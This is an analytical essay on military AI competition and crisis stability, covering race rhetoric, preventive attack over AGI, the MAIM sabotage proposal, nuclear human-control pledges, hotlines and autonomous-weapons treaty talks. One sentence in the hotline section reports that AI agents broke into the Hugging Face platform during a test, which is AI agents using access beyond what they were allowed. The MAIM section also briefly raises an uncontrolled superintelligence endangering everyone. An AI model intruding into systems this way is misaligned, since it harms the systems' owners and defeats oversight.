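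In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race language is risky even if there is no race. It encourages haste and makes cooperation look naive, and a rival that hears it may start to hurry too. The middle case in the example shows how this could happen. When the penalty for faults is 3, a state should rush as soon as it thinks its rival is more likely than not to rush. In his public strategy, Hegseth calls the competition a race five times and declares that "speed wins". A foreign planner who had been unsure whether the Americans would test their systems might reasonably conclude that they would not.

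The competition is real, whether or not people call it a race. Russia and Ukraine have built millions of drones, and armies need defences against them. That is a good reason to buy drones, but it doesn't justify skipping tests on the software that advises commanders.

It is hard to show that language alone has changed what a rival buys. The closest precedent is probably the false belief in a Soviet missile lead in the late 1950s. It helped build support for a large American missile force, and the Soviet Union later built up its own, though both governments had other reasons. Zatsepina (2026) argues in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that fear of falling behind in AI is already intensifying the security dilemma, but her analysis is conceptual and does not measure how much either side's fear has affected its purchases.

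### How haste could make a crisis worse

A military that skips tests may enter a crisis without knowing how often its systems fail. In 2024 Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but Kane and Chaudhry say nobody outside the programme can tell.

Once a crisis begins, commanders will want to use whatever is nearly ready. The Decoder's *The Pentagon’s new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a later strategy for American warships and Marine units. Under it, an "AI War Council" would decide in peacetime which rules on data sharing, classification and deployment to relax in wartime. Planning these changes is better than improvising them, provided somebody has also tested the systems under the relaxed rules.

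Hurried equipment sometimes works. In 1991 the United States sent two prototypes of a new radar aircraft, JSTARS, to the Gulf War, where they tracked Iraqi vehicles. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* reports that in November 2026 one company entered a Pentagon trial with a prototype bomber drone it had developed in two and a half weeks. During a war, soldiers find a weapon's faults by using it, and the next version can correct them, but if the weapon is fielded before a war, its first serious fault could start the fighting.

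Rivals would also have to guess how good these systems are. Kane and Chaudhry write that the US military used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. Michael says that choosing targets still depends less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and human investigation. A Chinese planner who believed Kane and Chaudhry might fear a crippling American attack on the opening day of a war, while one who believed Michael might take too many risks in a crisis. If the Pentagon does replace its models every few months, even a correct estimate will soon be out of date.

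### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

The argument for racing is most extreme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Some strategists think the first country to build it could dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that this belief undermines the case for racing, because if a lead would be decisive and states put survival first, a losing rival has a strong reason to attack before the race ends.

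*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the factors that make preventive attack more or less likely and applies them to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low. A state seems more likely to go to war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

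The preventive-war condition, which compares the fall in a state's chance of winning with the combined costs of war, suggests one possible reason. Suppose again that everything in dispute is worth 1, and that a state expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 once its rival has AGI. If war would cost each side 0.3, the combined cost is 0.6, and the fall of 0.3 is too small to justify an attack. Now suppose a state already has AGI and expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.95 to 0.5 once its rival catches up. If its new weapons cut its own costs to 0.05 while its rival's stay at 0.3, the combined cost is 0.35, which is less than the fall of 0.45, so the state gains by attacking.

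The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the nearest historical test. Even Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and peace campaigner, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons, but the United States let its monopoly end without attacking. This supports the finding that war is unlikely, although American leaders had few bombs in the early years and did not know exactly when the monopoly would end.

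The danger also depends on whether leaders believe the predictions. The newsletter Import AI summarises RAND's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have to bypass the government's normal procedures.

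According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. The analysis also predicts that China will watch American projects closely, so its government could become more convinced.

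### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of attack to prevent a race to superintelligence. They argue that a country that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of it and endanger everyone if it did not. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected this would not try to build it. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

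Sabotage could escalate through five levels:

1. Spying on a developer's messages, staff and buildings.
2. Secretly disrupting its work, for instance by making its chips fail more often.
3. Openly attacking its data centres or power stations with computer code.
4. Attacking the same places physically.
5. Widening the conflict, perhaps by threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because hacking and insiders could do enough damage. They claim Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers, since large data centres are hard to protect. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave it open to hackers. To make the standoff safer, they want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from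 cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their sites. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it, and each side would suspect the other of cheating.

As a pre-committed plan, MAIM has an important advantage over the German plan of 1914 because it gives leaders many options, and the least severe ones kill nobody. But its trigger is less clear than that of nuclear retaliation. A government can wait for a nuclear explosion, which is hard to mistake, before retaliating. Under MAIM, it would have to decide that a rival's research had become dangerous, perhaps while the same data centre was also serving ordinary customers. A state that buried its computers for protection could appear to be preparing to seize an advantage, and so provoke an attack.

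Even a good intelligence service would make many mistakes. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 large training projects are real bids for dominance. A service that recognises 90 per cent of these, but mistakes 5 per cent of the harmless projects for bids, will flag 18 real bids and 49 harmless projects. If its government sabotaged every project it flagged, nearly three-quarters of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

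RAND researchers have been prominent critics of the proposal. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed it in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. It adds that a country able to reach superintelligence before anyone struck could then block the attack, so the threat might not deter it. A rival that feared being too late would have to act earlier, on weaker evidence.

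Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent. The threat works only if each side knows the other is willing to carry it out. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend some methods because they leave few traces and because training runs often fail anyway, which makes sabotage hard to recognize. A government that never discovers the sabotage doesn't learn that its rival is willing to act, and one whose project fails for ordinary reasons may blame its rival.

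The best argument for threatening sabotage is that it would give governments a reason to accept inspections, which would make mistakes less likely. Supporters also see the standoff as temporary. This could work if inspections came early, but until then governments would be basing their threats on the poor information that inspections are supposed to improve.

The claim that MAIM is already the default has some theoretical support. In the simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The historical record supports the claim less. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges, but neither target belonged to a nuclear-armed state. American officials considered attacking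 China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, even though China had no bomb yet. No government is publicly known to have stopped a leading AI project by sabotage. This could mean that the projects do not yet look threatening enough, or that states are more reluctant to attack than MAIM assumes.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's breakthrough by making its AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. A government that expected to survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader or field untested systems, although this would not settle who wins the race.

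## Agreements and safeguards meant to slow a crisis

A state can prepare on its own to survive a rival's breakthrough, but other safeguards need the rival's cooperation. Governments have promised to keep machines from launching nuclear weapons, set up hotlines so that rivals don't mistake an accident for an attack, and discussed limits on weapons that choose their own targets. Few of these promises are legally binding, and a rival could verify compliance with even fewer.

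### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress wrote a similar principle into section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025. The table compares five such pledges.

| Pledge | What humans must do | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Control all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint paper for a treaty conference |
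| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Official summaries of a meeting |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Take positive action before forces carry out the president's decision | Statement of policy in US law |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI | Non-binding resolution |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Be involved in any major military operation | One official's spoken account |

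Section 1638 also provides that AI should not weaken the checks that confirm an order is genuine. It is a statement of policy, so it does not ban any particular system or set a penalty.

The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. A UN press release lists France, Russia, Israel and North Korea among the opponents, and the United States also voted against it. At least five of the nine nuclear-armed states therefore rejected the resolution, though several of them accept its central principle. One likely reason is its opening line, which calls nuclear disarmament the only absolute guarantee against nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a broader text on military AI won more support in committee, where the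 vote was 166 to 5.

The newest pledge is the broadest and the vaguest. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this pledge. Nobody has defined "major" or "involved" either, so the pledge arguably allows an officer to launch a swarm of drones that picks every target itself.

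On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the three leaders' declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Rivals cannot verify pledges not to automate nuclear launches, because states guard their launch software very closely. Some governments will probably keep these pledges anyway, since automatic launch appeals mainly to states that fear a strike could destroy their weapons before they can use them. North Korea, the clearest example of such a state, has not made this pledge.

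### When the human sees only what the machine shows

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, calls the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. He worries that commanders under pressure will choose from a menu of responses that an algorithm has written.

Suppose software reports to a president that an attack is under way, a second program lists three possible strikes, and the president picks the mildest. This satisfies the Biden-Xi statement because a person chose the strike, even though nobody decided to exclude the option of waiting. Russia's ministers were in a similar position in July 1914, when they had to choose between full mobilisation and backing down. Of the nuclear pledges in the table, only the 2022 paper clearly addresses this problem, because it covers the actions that inform a decision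 as well as the decision itself.

Two warning systems can both keep a human in control, but the human check is much more effective if that person has evidence besides the software's output. Suppose the software produces one convincing false alarm every 20 years. An officer who sees only the software's summary might stop half of these, so one would get through about every 40 years. If the officer could also check a separate radar, they might stop 95 per cent, and one would get through about every 400 years.

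In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret large amounts of data (quoted in Kimball, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Arms Control Association, 2026). It is unclear from the remark whether any of this software feeds the warnings a president would see.

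Kimball wants the nuclear powers to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. A firebreak might stop targeting software from proposing a strike on a rival's nuclear command posts without a person's separate approval. Each state would have to install its own firebreaks and trust the others to do the same.

### Rules for machines that meet at sea

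American and Soviet warships used to harass each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions, and stop aiming guns and missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks. Officers from the two navies also met every year to review what had gone wrong.

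Dangerous encounters became less common, though improving relations probably helped. The agreement needed no inspectors, because a captain could see whether the other ship was aiming at him. It did not prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships that had entered Soviet waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage.

CNAS's 2021 report proposed an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near another state's forces, and give the two militaries a way to discuss incidents afterwards. No states have announced such an agreement.

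Writing the rules would be harder than in 1972. A captain can judge what "keep clear" means in fog or a crowded strait, but programmers may have to turn it into a number, such as two kilometres. A rival who knows the number can place boats where a drone cannot pass without breaking the rule. Compliance would still be fairly easy to check, since radar can measure how close a drone came. A rival could not tell whether a person or a program had steered the drone, but this matters less for preventing collisions than where it went.

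American and Chinese experts have discussed related ideas since 2019, in unofficial talks run by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The talks do not bind either government. In 2020 the leaders of the two groups, John Allen and Fu Ying, suggested that their governments discuss which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons. The experts have also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Bessent's phrase "human being involved", which he left undefined, shows why a glossary is useful.

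### Will anyone answer the hotline?

Rules for conduct at sea would not cover an AI system that breaks into a foreign computer network. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. If a similar intrusion shut down a Chinese hospital during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might well suspect an American cyberattack.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue, due to meet by November, and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Bessent said that the dialogue had begun but that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

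The US and China first have to agree on which AI incidents count as serious. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested including unauthorised access by an autonomous agent, or an accidental attack that causes real physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affects nuclear command systems.

A government also cannot report an accident it has not heard about. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. China's government has more power over its companies but divides their supervision among several ministries and agencies.

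Hotlines have a mixed record in earlier crises.

- **1967.** During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were suddenly taking off from carriers nearby. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken this for intervention in the war.
- **2001.** After a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided, US officials struggled for hours to reach anyone senior in Beijing.
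- **2018.** American officers in Syria called their Russian counterparts about a force advancing on a base where US troops were stationed. The Russians said it was not theirs. The Americans bombed it and killed many Russian mercenaries.
- **2023.** After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.
- **May 2025.** Senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed by telephone to stop four days of fighting.

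In 2021 the American official Kurt Campbell complained that hotlines to China had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". Some Chinese officials object that such lines work like a seat belt for a reckless driver, because they make it safer for American forces to operate near China. Even so, Xi proposed a three-way crisis communication mechanism in Shenzhen, according to Taejun Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

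The Syrian case also shows that even when someone answers, the answer may be wrong or dishonest. A state that had deliberately launched a cyberattack could likewise use the new channel to call it an accident. The channel will be most useful if each side has reported a few embarrassing accidents in quiet times, so that the other has some reason to believe it in a crisis.

### Limits on the weapons themselves

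In 2023 the United States tried to address the pressure to field weapons early, which hotlines do not reduce, with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to test military AI for its intended uses, train the people who operate it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The first version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, which the final version left out.

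Each state judges its own compliance with the declaration, which does not limit how many weapons anyone builds. The United States sponsored it, but Hegseth's later board for waiving testing rules is hard to reconcile with the declaration's promise of rigorous testing. In October 2026 the United States also told a UN committee that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

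Talks on binding rules for autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

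Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several meetings during the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). On 21 November, the conference settled on a weaker mandate that gives states two years "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, which may or may not be binding (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026)). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The campaigner Beatrice Fihn called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)). Fihn seems closer to the truth, because the states that blocked a treaty mandate this time can also block a binding text in 2028.

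Even a successful treaty might do little to slow a crisis, because its supporters mainly want to protect people from machines that kill without human judgment. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target humans, and on unpredictable ones (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The first ban would still allow attacks by drones on other drones and uncrewed ships, which is how a flash war would start. The ban on unpredictable weapons could matter more, since neither side can predict how two swarms will react to each other. But a state could claim its weapons were predictable, and nobody could test them against the enemy's in advance.

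The treaty's supporters could negotiate without the states that object, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That would avoid the consensus rule but probably leave out the countries with the largest programmes. Even so, the landmine treaty made the weapon less respectable among states that never joined. But fear of an enemy can undo this effect. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty.

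### Checking a promise about software

The most common objection to limits on military AI is that nobody can verify them, because a state can secretly change a weapon's autonomy setting. A ban without verification can fail badly. In the 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

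In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the record of each attack instead of the weapon. Their method would work roughly like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and the operator's command to fire.
2. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from the record. Changing even one character of the record would produce a different code.
3. The state keeps the record secret but deposits the code with an international body.
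4. After a suspicious attack, inspectors ask for the record and confirm that it still produces the same code.

A record of how a weapon was used would make it hard for a state to claim falsely afterwards that a human had made the decision. It would not show that the weapon lacks an autonomous mode, and a state could refuse to hand it over. Checking the record would also take days or weeks, so it could help to enforce a treaty but would come too late to calm most crises.

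In a crisis, it is better to regulate what outsiders can see, as the 1972 agreement did. For example, two governments could agree to keep their drone fleets a certain distance apart, and they could check that distance with radar and satellites whatever software the drones were running. If both fleets fly at 150 kilometres an hour and start 300 kilometres apart, they need an hour to meet. If they start 30 kilometres apart, they need six minutes. Long-range missiles would shorten these times. Such an agreement would be politically difficult because, in a dispute over territory, each side often sends its drones to show that it has a right to be there.

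A state can adopt some safeguards without verifying that its rival does the same. Given the payoffs described earlier for the race to field military AI, a state should test its systems whatever its rival does if failures would do enough harm.

### When waiting is dangerous

Military planners also object that a delay can lose a battle or even a war. In June 1941, Stalin kept his forces from fully preparing because he feared provoking Germany. The Soviet air force lost more than a thousand aircraft on the first day of the invasion, many of them on the ground. A government that had promised to pause before responding could suffer similar losses, and a rival who knew about the pause could plan around it.

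Waiting instead of striking first has sometimes turned out better than it seemed at the time. On the morning of 6 October 1973, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, expected Egypt and Syria to attack within hours. She rejected a pre-emptive air strike because she feared losing American support. Israel took heavy losses in the first days, but it was not defeated, and the United States flew in weapons.

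Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how much damage the delay would do if it is. Suppose a ten-minute pause would expose 60 per cent of false alarms, and acting on a false alarm would do 500 units of damage. If the alarm is false, the pause prevents 300 units of damage on average. If the alarm is real and the government's forces are well protected, the pause might add 30 units. The government should then wait unless it thinks the chance of a real attack is above 91 per cent. If its forces are easy to destroy and the delay would add 700 units, it should wait only if the chance is below 30 per cent.

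The objection to agreed pauses is strongest where an attack could be decisive within minutes. An agreement could exempt ship-defence guns such as the Phalanx, which are too short-range to threaten distant targets. Exempting nuclear retaliation on the same grounds is much harder because a mistake would do far more harm. A government whose nuclear forces are vulnerable to attack might promise to pause and then break its promise in a crisis. Its rival could make the promise easier to keep by not building weapons that threaten those forces.
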